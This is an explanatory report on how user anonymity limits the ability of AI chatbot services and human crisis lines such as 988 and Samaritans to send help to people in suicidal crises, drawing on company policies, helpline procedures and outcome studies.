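# User anonymity and the ability of AI services to intervene in crises

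## What anonymity and intervention mean in a chat service

Many people talk to AI chatbots about personal problems, including thoughts of suicide, and some write about hurting other people. A company that detects such a conversation may want to do more than have its model reply. It might put the user in touch with a counsellor, alert a relative or call an ambulance. Most of these steps require knowing something about who the user is or where they are, and users often give neither. Anonymity may make people more willing to talk about such things, but it can also leave the company unable to send help.

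Consider an invented user, Dana, who opens a general-purpose chatbot at two in the morning and writes that they intend to die before it gets light. Dana gives no name and does not mention a place. What the company can do depends on what else it holds:

- Dana has not logged in. The company has the conversation and some technical data about the connection, which may point to a country or a city. The chatbot can reply with care and give a helpline number for the likely country.
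- Dana has an account under an email address. The company can now connect tonight's message with earlier conversations, and it can write to Dana after the chat window closes. It still has no address to give an ambulance service.
- Dana's account also lists a sister, who agreed months ago to act as a contact. The company can alert the sister, who probably knows where Dana lives.
- Dana pays for a subscription, so the company has a name and a billing address. It could pass these to emergency services, but Dana may be somewhere else tonight.
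- Dana types the address of the building they are in. Responders can go there even if nobody ever learns Dana's surname.

A service can know who a user is without knowing where they are. Locatability is the chance that a service can use what it knows about a user to work out where to send help in time. A user with a verified name but an old address may be hard to locate, while an unnamed user who mentions a hotel and room number is easy to locate. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in August 2025 that it might refer some users to the police, the news site Futurism asked how the company was working out users' precise locations for emergency responders.

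### Anonymity, confidentiality and privacy

In everyday speech, "anonymous" covers both anonymous and pseudonymous use, which differ a good deal in practice. Use is anonymous when the service cannot link the conversation to a real person with the data it holds. It is pseudonymous when the person has a stable account or number that does not by itself reveal their legal identity.

Telephone helplines show the difference between pseudonymous and anonymous use. Callers usually remain anonymous in the everyday sense, as Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) point out in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*. But Lifeline, the largest such helpline in Australia, routinely recorded each caller's telephone number, along with the time and length of the call, the region it came from and the problems the caller raised. Lifeline encrypted the numbers before giving the records to the researchers,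 who assumed that all calls from one encrypted number came from one person. On that assumption, they sorted 411,725 calls into 98,174 callers and found that 3% of the callers had made 60% of the calls. These callers were pseudonymous, since the researchers could link their calls without knowing their names. Callers with blocked numbers, whose calls the researchers excluded, were closer to anonymous because no number linked one call to the next.

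The assumption behind that count also applies to chat accounts. Two people may share a phone or a login, and one person may have several accounts. A stable account gives a service a history, but not always the history of the person typing.

A user can also be pseudonymous to one organisation and fully identified to another. The researchers had only codes and could not have phoned anyone back, but Lifeline had the phone numbers, and a telephone company could often have matched those numbers to names. A service that cannot identify Dana may therefore still hold data that the police could use to do so.

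Confidentiality is a promise not to pass on what someone says, usually with stated exceptions. The person making the promise may know who the speaker is. A therapist keeps what a patient says confidential but knows the patient's name, address and history, so the patient is not anonymous. Someone who posts about their despair on a public forum without giving a name is anonymous, but nobody there has promised to keep the post confidential.

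Privacy is a wider idea, and concerns how much information about a person others collect, see and use. An unidentified caller on a recorded line is anonymous but has given up some privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read flagged conversations under confidentiality and data protection requirements. A user whose messages they read has lost some privacy, even if they all keep the contents confidential.

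Users may not draw these distinctions when they write. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, observe that chatbots seem to offer privacy without judgment, and that people expect privacy when they disclose a mental health struggle. They also find that current AI systems lack protections equivalent to those of HIPAA, the US law on health information, and that users disclose intimate details without clearly knowing how long companies keep this information or what they use it for. Dana may well believe the chatbot offers something like a therapist's confidentiality, when Dana's connection just has no name attached to it.

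### The ladder of interventions

The steps available to a service can be ordered roughly by how much it has to know about the user to take them. This order does not reflect how useful or drastic the steps are.

| Step | What happens | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | The model responds to the user's distress and encourages them to seek help | The conversation |
| Helpline number | The model or an on-screen notice gives the details of a crisis line | The user's country, or a directory that covers many countries |
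| Warm handoff | The service connects the user directly to a human helper | A live channel to the user |
| Message to a person chosen beforehand | The service alerts a friend, relative or carer | An account, and the contact's details |
| Emergency services | Responders go to the user | The user's present location |
| Police referral | The service passes the user's data to law enforcement because it fears harm | Data from which the police can identify the user |

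ChatGPT already covers the lowest two steps. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains the model to acknowledge the feelings of someone who writes about hurting themselves and to steer them towards help. At that time the model referred users in the United States to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, users in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to an international directory. The user still has to contact the crisis line, which is a phone, text or chat service staffed by people who support callers in acute distress. Crisis lines have their own rules about callers they cannot identify.

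In a warm handoff, a provider directly connects a person to a higher level of care, so the person does not have to start again with a stranger. Saltz and Leibowicz take the term from clinical practice and leave open whether a chatbot can do this at all. A warm handoff does not require the user's name, though the helper who takes over may ask for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a procedure, available since May 2026, for messaging a person the user has chosen. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short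 message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the chat. OpenAI does not need to know where the user is, because the contact may already know.

Active rescue means sending emergency services to keep a person at risk of suicide alive, with or without their consent. In a police referral, the service gives a user's data to law enforcement because it fears harm, and the police then decide what to do with it. The same officers may respond in both cases. OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

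Escalation means any step that takes a conversation beyond the model and the user. It includes the top four rows of the identity ladder, from the warm handoff to the police referral, and review by the company's own staff. OpenAI's staff do this review before the company messages any trusted contact or makes any referral to the police.

### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Suppose the company does have Dana's address. To protect Dana, it would disclose Dana's own words. Dana can agree to that, refuse it, or have agreed to it in advance. If Dana refuses, the company has to decide whether to respect a choice that Dana made in a crisis and might not make the next day. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation, which gives some support both to intervening despite a refusal and to waiting.

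Dana would suffer most of the harm from a wrong decision in either direction. Some people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that active rescue is often fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of violence from law enforcement. Some avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital.

Suppose Dana had instead written about killing a former colleague. The colleague has not agreed to any of this and probably does not know about the danger. Dana's refusal cannot settle the matter, because someone else would suffer the harm. The hard questions are mostly about evidence: how likely the act is, how soon it might happen, and how sure the company should be before it gives a user's data to the police. A false alarm, meaning a case flagged as dangerous when no serious harm would have followed, could send the police to the home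 of someone who was only venting or writing fiction.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might refer a user to law enforcement over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect people's privacy. In April 2026 it said more firmly that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. According to the same document, OpenAI offers users at risk of self-harm local crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help. Imminent risk here means a judgement that a person is likely to seriously harm themselves or someone else very soon, and each organisation sets its own threshold.

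A conversation about a planned attack is as private as one about a planned suicide, so privacy alone does not explain the difference in treatment. The argument also depends on the premise that another person's safety can outweigh the user's privacy, but the user's own safety cannot, or cannot as easily. Not all human services accept that premise. Saltz and Leibowicz write that clinicians have a duty to breach confidentiality when a patient poses an imminent risk, and that some hotlines call law enforcement when a caller seems about to attempt suicide.

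The Trusted Contact feature partly avoids the dispute, because the user consents at a calmer time and can remove the contact whenever they like. It does not help users who never set it up, and anonymous users cannot set it up because they have no account. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent about signs of acute distress, so the decision does not rest with the teenager alone.

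### How many users this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that in any given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have at least one conversation with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure uses a looser definition and counts messages rather than users, so it can't be used to check the first.

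The post did not give a number of users. Three weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's developer conference that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, a figure that Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted down from the keynote. The arithmetic is then:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported the same result. That is about one weekly user in 670. For comparison, Lifeline received 884,000 crisis calls in all of 2014, though that figure counts calls about every kind of crisis, not people showing suicidal intent.

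OpenAI called the estimate an initial analysis and warned that it might change materially. Rare events are hard to count, and the company accepted some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. With 800 million users, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point is 80,000 people. An indicator of *potential* planning or intent also covers a range of situations, so the figure is not a count of people at imminent risk, and many of these users will not have been in Dana's position.

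No newer estimate seems to have replaced the one from autumn 2025. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still based its estimate of more than a million users a week on that data. OpenAI has grown since then, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of "our collective 1.2B weekly users". If the rate of 0.15% still held, that would mean 1.8 million people a week. This extrapolation is uncertain because the models and the people using them have changed since 2025, and "collective" may include users of products other than ChatGPT.

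Even the older figure is large enough to limit what a company can do by hand. If staff reviewed the conversations of each of those 1.2 million people once a week, they would have to complete about 7,100 reviews an hour, day and night. OpenAI's estimate also isn't broken down by account status or location, so it doesn't show how many of these people an ambulance could have found.

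## How crisis lines treat callers they cannot identify

Crisis lines have talked to anonymous callers for decades, but they disagree about what to do when such a caller is close to death. Some will send an ambulance against the caller's wishes if they can locate the caller, while others refuse on principle.

### Why callers may stay unnamed

Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls across the UK and Ireland, says it does not ask who is calling because a stranger can be easier to talk to than a friend, whose feelings or opinion the caller might worry about. Anonymity also helps crisis lines reach people whom other services miss. *How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2021) describes crisis lines as support for those who cannot or do not want to use professional help. *Application of a Digital Mental Health Clinic in Secondary Schools*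 (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists stigma, embarrassment and worries about confidentiality among the barriers to young people seeking help.

Samaritans works hard to keep its volunteers from learning who is contacting them. Their phones do not display callers' numbers, and they do not see the addresses of people who email. The charity shreds letters after answering them. As a result, it cannot contact people who share no details, except by replying to an email.

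Callers to the 988 Lifeline in the United States (unrelated to Australia's Lifeline) do not have to say who or where they are. However, in a statement updated in August 2026, the service warns them that "confidential" and "anonymous" do not mean the same thing. Counsellors take notes, and the line's systems may collect a general location, an IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) and recordings or transcripts. Local centres keep records of each contact for at least three years, and in some states personal information goes into insurance claims. A caller who gives no name is therefore often pseudonymous to 988 rather than anonymous.

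### When a line acts without consent

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independently run centres, and its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets minimum rules for all of them. Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line for transgender people, opposes those rules, and in *The Problem With 988* (2024) it calls for an end to interventions without consent. Self Injury Support, a UK charity, takes a position between the two. The table covers only suicide and self-harm.

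| Line | When it sends help without consent | Who decides | What the caller is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans | The caller is a child, or an adult who cannot make decisions about their own safety | Volunteers pass concerns to a central safeguarding team | Volunteers explore the caller's own wishes first |
| 988 Lifeline | The caller is at imminent risk or has begun an attempt, and less invasive steps have failed | The counsellor, ideally with a supervisor's approval | Counsellors seek agreement first, but the policy has no separate duty to announce a dispatch |
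| Self Injury Support | The caller risks significant harm or death, and has said who and where they are | Staff | Staff always say that they are contacting emergency services |
| Trans Lifeline | It rejects the practice | The caller | Help requires the caller's agreement |

Samaritans considers whether an adult caller is able to decide for themselves, as well as how much danger they are in. Its examples of callers who are not able to decide are people who do not understand the risks, cannot remember their situation, or lose consciousness during the call. These exceptions do not cover an adult who understands what they are doing and refuses help. Even when an exception applies, the charity says it can act only if it has information that identifies the caller.

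Samaritans reports in *Our principles* that its Safeguarding Hub handled 3,790 concerns about callers in one year and made 1,198 referrals, roughly one for every three concerns, to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or the police. The figures cover children and abuse as well as suicide, so they don't show how often the charity sends help to a suicidal adult.

Nightlines, the listening services that students run at universities in the UK and Ireland, do not let volunteers assess whether a caller has the mental capacity to decide, a judgement on which Samaritans relies. The Nightline Association's *Suicide calls* sets out this rule, and its template *Suicide policy and procedure* explains that volunteers are not qualified mental health practitioners. Volunteers must instead offer to call for help when a caller expresses imminent suicidal intent or has already acted on it, and the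 association recommends repeating the offer. If someone who has already acted comes to a Nightline in person, volunteers call for help immediately.

Staff at CALM, a UK suicide prevention charity, break confidentiality without consent when they understand that an act of self-harm has become life-threatening, according to the charity's *Helpline confidentiality policy*.

Even crisis lines that give suicidal callers a great deal of freedom apply different rules to threats against other people. Nightline Association's *Risk of imminent harm*, a separate policy, requires volunteers to treat a caller who poses an imminent risk to someone else as a safeguarding matter. Nightlines must also report information about terrorism, according to the association's *Third party disclosure policy*. OpenAI's different treatment of suicide risk and threats to others therefore has a precedent among human services.

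### An imminent-risk call, step by step

Suppose Dana phones 988 instead of opening a chatbot. The policy and its companion, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide*, take the counsellor through these steps:

1. **Ask.** The counsellor asks whether Dana has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether Dana has done anything to harm themselves today. Both questions are compulsory, though the wording can vary. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation.
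2. **Assess.** If Dana has had such thoughts, the counsellor explores four things: desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers", meaning whatever helps to protect Dana. If Dana has already acted, the counsellor first finds out whether an attempt is in progress.
3. **Judge how close the danger is.** The counsellor decides whether Dana is at imminent risk. 988's threshold is that serious harm or death is likely in the very near future unless someone acts.
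4. **Build a safety plan.** Dana and the counsellor agree on warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to turn to, and how to make the surroundings safer.
5. **Try the least invasive help.** If a plan is not enough, a relative might stay with Dana or take them to hospital, or a mobile crisis team might visit. Counsellors must consider the available alternatives before they request emergency services.
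6. **Seek agreement.** Emergency help counts as voluntary only if Dana asks for it or accepts it without coercion.
7. **Send help without agreement.** The counsellor does this as a last resort, if Dana is at imminent risk and is unwilling or unable to take steps to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress.
8. **Check and review.** The centre must try to confirm that responders reached Dana, for example by staying on the line or asking the emergency call centre. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

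At step 7 the policy no longer leaves the counsellor a choice about whether to request help, but responders still have to find Dana.

Most of the discretion lies in step 3. Local centres write their own procedures within the national rules, and Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* lets the counsellor judge imminent risk with a supervisor "if available". Practice has varied widely in the past. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, an analysis for the nonprofit that runs 988, cites 2007 figures from four centres, one of which sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Those figures predate the common policy, and the centres' callers may have differed, but Drapeau notes that two counsellors can still judge the same caller differently under the definition of imminent risk.

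Researchers monitored calls to the network in 2003 and 2004. In that study, which Drapeau describes, centres sent emergency services in 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. In 10 of the others, counsellors did not start a rescue. Because of these findings, the network tightened its rules and introduced guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

### How a line finds a caller

When someone dials 911, the US emergency number, the call centre can receive location data from the phone network. 988 cannot, and its counsellors cannot trace a call, according to 988 Lifeline. If a caller will not or cannot say where they are, the counsellor gives 911 their phone number, or their IP address if they are using web chat, and 911 operators try to locate them. The Markup, a US news site, describes the process as workable but sometimes cumbersome. A phone number may be registered to an old address, and an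 IP address may point to the wrong town. 988 Lifeline warns that both often fail to show where the person is.

A friend can sometimes provide information about a person in crisis that the technology does not. When someone calls 988 about another person, the guide tells counsellors to collect contact details for both. It recommends letting the caller stay anonymous only if naming them could increase the danger to either person, or if the report matters more than who made it, such as when a stranger sees someone in immediate danger. This makes it easier for people in crisis to stay anonymous than for people who call about someone else.

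988 uses most callers' approximate location only to choose a centre to answer them. The line used to route calls by area code. In an example from UNH Law's *988 and the Future of Geolocation Services*, a caller in New Hampshire with a Massachusetts number would reach a centre in Massachusetts. Georouting instead uses the general area where the phone connects to the network. Geolocation, which 911 uses, gives the position of the phone itself.

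US rules require carriers to georoute 988 calls and texts using deliberately imprecise location data. The data must be coarse enough to hide the phone's precise location and the cell tower it is using, according to the FCC's guide to the text rules, *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025). For calls, nationwide carriers had to comply by 13 January 2025 and smaller ones have until 14 December 2026, according to Communications Daily's *Correction* (2024). For texts, the deadlines are 16 April 2027 for nationwide carriers and 16 October 2028 for smaller ones. The text rule covers messages between phone numbers, so it does not apply to the chat window on 988's website.

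Before 988 launched, its administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, argued in *Geolocation and 988* that precise location would reduce delays in the rare cases that needed emergency services. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the regulator that it could support georouting only if this was not a step towards locating people in distress without their consent. 988 Lifeline says pinpoint location is currently "not under active consideration".

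In Drapeau's figures, counsellors at the larger of two groups of 988 centres sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls (2.0%) between the fiscal years 2020 and 2023. The caller had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not agreed in 16,402. In the other 5,578, about one in seven, responders could not locate the person. The same happened in about one in ten dispatches by the smaller group, which provides national back-up. These shares are rough because the centres reported the numbers themselves, with gaps and inconsistent categories. They also omit cases in which a counsellor had too little information to send anyone.

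988 Lifeline publicly states in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* that over half of emergency dispatches have the caller's consent. In the larger group, callers consented to 51% of dispatches excluding people whom responders never found, and 43% including them. In the back-up group, callers consented to over half of dispatches either way.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe a woman who called a hotline at Beijing Normal University in the middle of the night during the pandemic and said she would kill herself within a few hours. The hotline's system displayed a location, but staff later realised that it was the area where her phone was registered. The counsellor could not get her name, identity number or an emergency contact. A supervisor called the police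 while the counsellor kept her talking.

The police had to work out which area the caller was in before they could assign anyone to look for her. China allowed them to use phone location technology only in criminal cases, and in a mental health emergency an officer would usually go to the person's listed home address. The search took what Chen and colleagues call an "excruciatingly long time". The counsellor eventually calmed the caller, she agreed not to attempt suicide, and the police stopped looking. Chen's team advised other hotlines to learn the national rules on phone location in advance and never to leave a counsellor alone with such a call.

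A crisis line can get help to a caller it cannot identify if the call comes from a known, fixed location. Xu and colleagues studied a school service, also in China, that let students call a psychologist from soundproof booths. The psychologist saw no name or phone number and could not call back, but each booth was on a known campus. In a crisis, the psychologist could alert an emergency contact, who could act to prevent a suicide. This works only while the student is still in the booth.

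### The dispute over rescue without consent

Some crisis lines send help even when a caller refuses it. They argue that a refusal in a crisis may not express what the person really wants. 988 Lifeline gave three reasons for this in a September 2024 statement. Suicidal people usually remain ambivalent about dying, as someone who chooses to call a suicide prevention line appears to be. Acute distress can narrow a person's thinking until they cannot see any way to end their pain except suicide, which psychologists call cognitive constriction. Psychosis or drugs may impair their judgement further.

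These grounds do not all support the same policy. Samaritans already accepts the last one, since it acts for adults who cannot decide for themselves. The argument from cognitive constriction would justify overriding far more refusals, because if the distress that comes with suicidal thoughts is enough to discount a refusal, hardly any suicidal caller could validly refuse. A defender of 988 can answer that its counsellors override refusals only at imminent risk or during an attempt, when the person may die before they can reconsider.

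A caller's ambivalence about dying is only limited evidence that they want to be stopped, because its meaning depends on what they knew about the line. Someone who calls a line knowing that it may send the police has given some sign of wanting to be stopped. A caller who picks Trans Lifeline because it rejects that practice may be just as ambivalent, but their choice suggests that they don't want to be stopped.

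Critics also argue that a rescue can harm the person, and 988 Lifeline concedes much of this. Its statement acknowledges the danger of police violence, especially to minority groups. It also says that officers at the door may out a young gay person to their parents, that a hospital bill can add to the money troubles that contributed to the crisis, and that the experience can deter someone from asking for help again. 988 Lifeline concludes that counsellors need better training and more alternatives to the police. Trans Lifeline, whose report draws mainly on the accounts of people who have sought help, concludes that interventions without consent should end.

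Another objection is that counsellors may be unable to tell reliably who will attempt suicide tonight, in which case some of the people they send police to would have survived anyway. Drapeau quotes a 2006 article by Simon, who wrote that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists" because suicide risk can change from minute to minute. This objection has little force once an attempt is in progress, because nobody has to predict whether the person will act. CALM and 988 both intervene without consent at that point. Anyone who opposes rescue even then has to argue from the caller's right to decide or from the harm that responders may do.

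Mad in America (2022), an outlet critical of psychiatry, reported complaints that the network behind 988 called itself anonymous while its centres secretly had calls traced. When the network revised its policy in December 2022, it dropped the term "active rescue", but a former crisis line director told the outlet that little had changed in practice. CLASP (2024), a US policy group, objected that the authorities had released no data on how many people end up in forced psychiatric treatment after contacting 988. 988 concedes that some harms occur, but without such data neither it nor its critics can show how common they are.

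### Volunteers who never learn what happened

Anonymity also affects the people who answer, who may spend an hour with a suicidal caller and never find out whether that person lived. After a dispatch, 988 must confirm that responders arrived, which gives its counsellors an answer in some of these cases. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies and found that not knowing the outcome of calls can contribute to burnout. In one of the studies, rules against intervening left volunteers feeling confused and vulnerable, and some considered quitting.

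The later survey by Willems and colleagues suggests that the burden is usually modest. It covered 543 volunteers at a Dutch line that offers only a listening ear. On a scale from 1 (not at all stressful) to 5 (very stressful), they rated not knowing how a conversation had affected an anonymous caller at 1.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the rule against intervening and 2.8 for talking to a suicidal caller. Volunteers who found the uncertainty more stressful tended to report more general distress, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and a single survey cannot show which caused which. Only 39% of the line's volunteers responded, and the survey missed people who had already left, perhaps because of this strain.

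## What is known about results on anonymous helplines and after active rescue

Callers to crisis lines tend to feel better by the end of the call, but researchers usually lose track of them afterward. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) found 33 peer-reviewed studies from 1990 to May 2018 that measured whether crisis lines work. They rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design could easily have distorted the results. About half measured only changes during the call or at its end. They concluded that there was initial support for crisis lines but no high-quality evidence that they work. A later review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, covers nine studies of telephone lines. All nine found less suicidal distress after calls, though they measured it in very different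 ways.

### What changes during a call

In their 2003–2004 study, Mishara and colleagues had silent monitors rate 1,431 calls to the Hopeline Network, a forerunner of 988, as Hoffberg and colleagues describe. The study's findings on attempts in progress led 988's network to tighten its rules. Anonymity was not an obstacle because the monitors did not need callers' names or have to contact them later, so they could include callers who would never have agreed to an interview. Callers' moods improved on average, but many of the individual measures did not change. Callers did better when the helper was supportive and made good contact with them.

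The monitors also found that helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in about half of the calls and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Twice, a helper did not start a rescue for a caller at imminent risk, so the researchers did. The average improvement therefore includes some calls that may have done harm.

In a 2007 study led by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University, suicidal callers to eight US centres rated their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die at the start and end of the call, and all three fell. In the following weeks, hopelessness and pain fell further but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again, according to the summary in Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*.

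Ratings like these cannot show how much of the improvement the call caused. People tend to call when they feel worst, and acute suicidal crises often pass, so some callers would have felt better anyway. A randomised trial could measure the call's effect, but a helpline could not ethically leave half of its suicidal callers unanswered.

Neither of the two randomised trials in the review compared calling with not calling. One compared programmes for relatives and friends of suicidal men, and its design and reporting had so many problems that the reviewers doubted its findings. The other, by Gould's team, compared counsellors who had taken a suicide intervention course called ASIST with counsellors who had not. Monitors rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor (95% confidence interval 1.39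 to 2.18), which is good evidence that the counsellor's approach matters.

### What callers report later

For the 2025 study, interviewers phoned 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of twelve US centres in 2020 or 2021. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped them a little or a lot, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

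Several steps of selection lie behind these percentages. Counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to contact them again, and 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of those at random, of whom 620 turned out to be eligible. They failed to interview 183 of the 620, mostly because they could not reach them. Suppose that every caller who refused or missed an interview had found the call useless. The share of callers helped would then be:

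(900 ÷ 1,169) × (424 ÷ 620) ≈ 0.53

Even on that pessimistic assumption, about half of the callers approached felt that the call had helped. This result excludes callers in the greatest danger, because counsellors did not approach anyone who needed emergency services. If a caller had died before the interview, the researchers might have known only that nobody answered the phone. The 88.1% also depends on callers' guesses about what they would have done without the call.

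A study from April 2026 used national death records, so it did not need to contact callers. According to Scientific American, Patel and colleagues estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after July 2022 if 988 had not launched. They expected 39,901 deaths and counted 35,529, or 11% fewer, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Deaths were 18.2% lower than expected in the states where answered calls rose most, compared with 10.6% lower in the states with low uptake.

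The gap between the two groups of states is consistent with 988 having prevented deaths. However, the low-uptake states saw almost the same fall as the country as a whole, so other causes may account for much of the fall, or the model may have predicted too many deaths. In two further checks reported by Fortune (2026), the reductions were smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and England saw no similar change. Fortune describes England as having no comparable lifeline, but Samaritans was taking calls there throughout, so the comparison is with a country that did not launch a new number.

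The line's limited reach is another reason for caution about crediting 988 with preventing one in nine expected deaths among young people. In a mid-2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, less than 1% of US adults had used 988 for themselves, compared with 6% of people in serious distress. To have prevented that many deaths, the line must have reached many of the young people who would otherwise have died. That is possible, since distressed people use it far more than others do, but Patel's team did not claim to have shown that 988 was the only reason deaths were lower than expected.

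### How anonymity weakens the evidence

None of these studies compares anonymous callers with identified ones, so they cannot show whether anonymity itself helps. Anonymity also limits what researchers can learn about the callers. *Predictors of Suicide Ideation and Attempt Planning* (Shepherd, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) analysed 32,889 counselling calls to a New Zealand line. Counsellors had recorded suicidal thoughts in 8.0% of the calls and suicide planning in 2.1%, but they had not recorded age, gender or ethnicity, because those details might have identified someone. Researchers therefore could not use these records to check whether the line was reaching Māori, whose suicide rate is about twice New Zealand's overall rate.

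Following callers up is harder still. A study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, described by Hoffberg and colleagues, had results a week later for only 8.7% of its original sample. The callers lost to follow-up may also differ from the rest. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports that a Chinese hotline tried to contact 2,000 high-risk young callers over a year. It could not reach 344 of them, who had more often reported a strong intent to die when they first rang. Of the 1,656 it reached, 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act in that time, and the share among all 2,000 was probably higher.

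Researchers can avoid these losses if the service knows who its callers are. The only study that Hoffberg's team rated at low risk of bias was of a helpline for older people in Hong Kong. The researchers used identity card numbers to match its users with coroners' records, which they could not have done for an anonymous line. Among men who used the helpline, 86.3 per 100,000 died by suicide, compared with 32.6 per 100,000 older men in general. For women the rates were 42.8 and 16.7. People who seek help are already at higher risk, so the higher rates don't mean that the helpline failed.

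The US Veterans Crisis Line can also match callers to their medical records. In one analysis of 13,444 referred callers in 2010, most attended an in-person appointment within a week. An anonymous line has to ask callers whether they sought treatment, and it can ask only those who left contact details.

### How often lines send emergency services

988's dispatch rate is about 2% across all callers, but much higher among the minority who are in immediate danger. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, asked counsellors at eight centres to fill in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. Between February and September 2012, 132 counsellors reported 491 such calls. The table combines the study's results with figures from Drapeau.

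| Calls counted | Number of calls | Emergency services sent | Sent without the caller's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls to the larger group of 988 centres, 2020–2023 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| Callers at risk of suicide, 2007 study | 1,085 | 12.6% | Not given |
| Callers judged to be at imminent risk, 2012 | 491 | 43.4% | 24.6% |
| Attempts in progress, 2012 (part of the 491) | 99 | 76.8% | 47.5% |

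The last column of the first row gives a range because the centres did not record whether people responders never found had agreed. "Without agreement" also includes cases where the person did not refuse. 988 Lifeline's current guide counts an intervention as involuntary if the person is medically unable to agree. If centres have followed that definition, the figures include some people who could not answer, and so overstate how often counsellors overrode a refusal.

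On 76.4% of the 491 calls from people at imminent risk, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe, such as making a safety plan, accepting a follow-up call or involving someone they knew. On 39.1%, the danger fell enough during the call that the counsellor saw no need for emergency services.

Callers who engaged well with the counsellor were less likely to face intervention without their agreement (18.2% of calls, against 53.7% for those who engaged little). Gould and colleagues see this as a reason to build a good relationship with the caller. The emergency may also be what limits engagement, since someone who has already begun a suicide attempt may be less able to talk.

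Whether a volunteer or a paid staff member answers also seems to matter. Volunteers intervened without the caller's agreement on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers worked an average of 6.6 hours a week and paid staff 28.5, so the volunteers had less practice with such calls. Nobody could check whether either group had judged the danger correctly, so the study gives no rate of false alarms.

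The person in crisis is less likely to agree to a dispatch when a friend or relative makes the call. In Drapeau's data for 163 centres between April and September 2021, 59% of the 2,242 dispatches after calls about someone else went ahead without that person's agreement, compared with 44% of the 9,145 dispatches in the centres' main count. Responders could not find the person in 8% of the dispatches after calls about someone else and 10% of those in the main count. This difference is too small, and the records too uneven, to show that relatives helped responders find the person, though relatives often know where the person is.

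These totals may also mix suicide risk with other dangers. According to *Reasons for contacting a crisis line and the initiation of emergency dispatches*, crisis lines send emergency services mainly for imminent suicide risk, but also in cases of homicide, abuse and other violence.

### What happens after responders arrive

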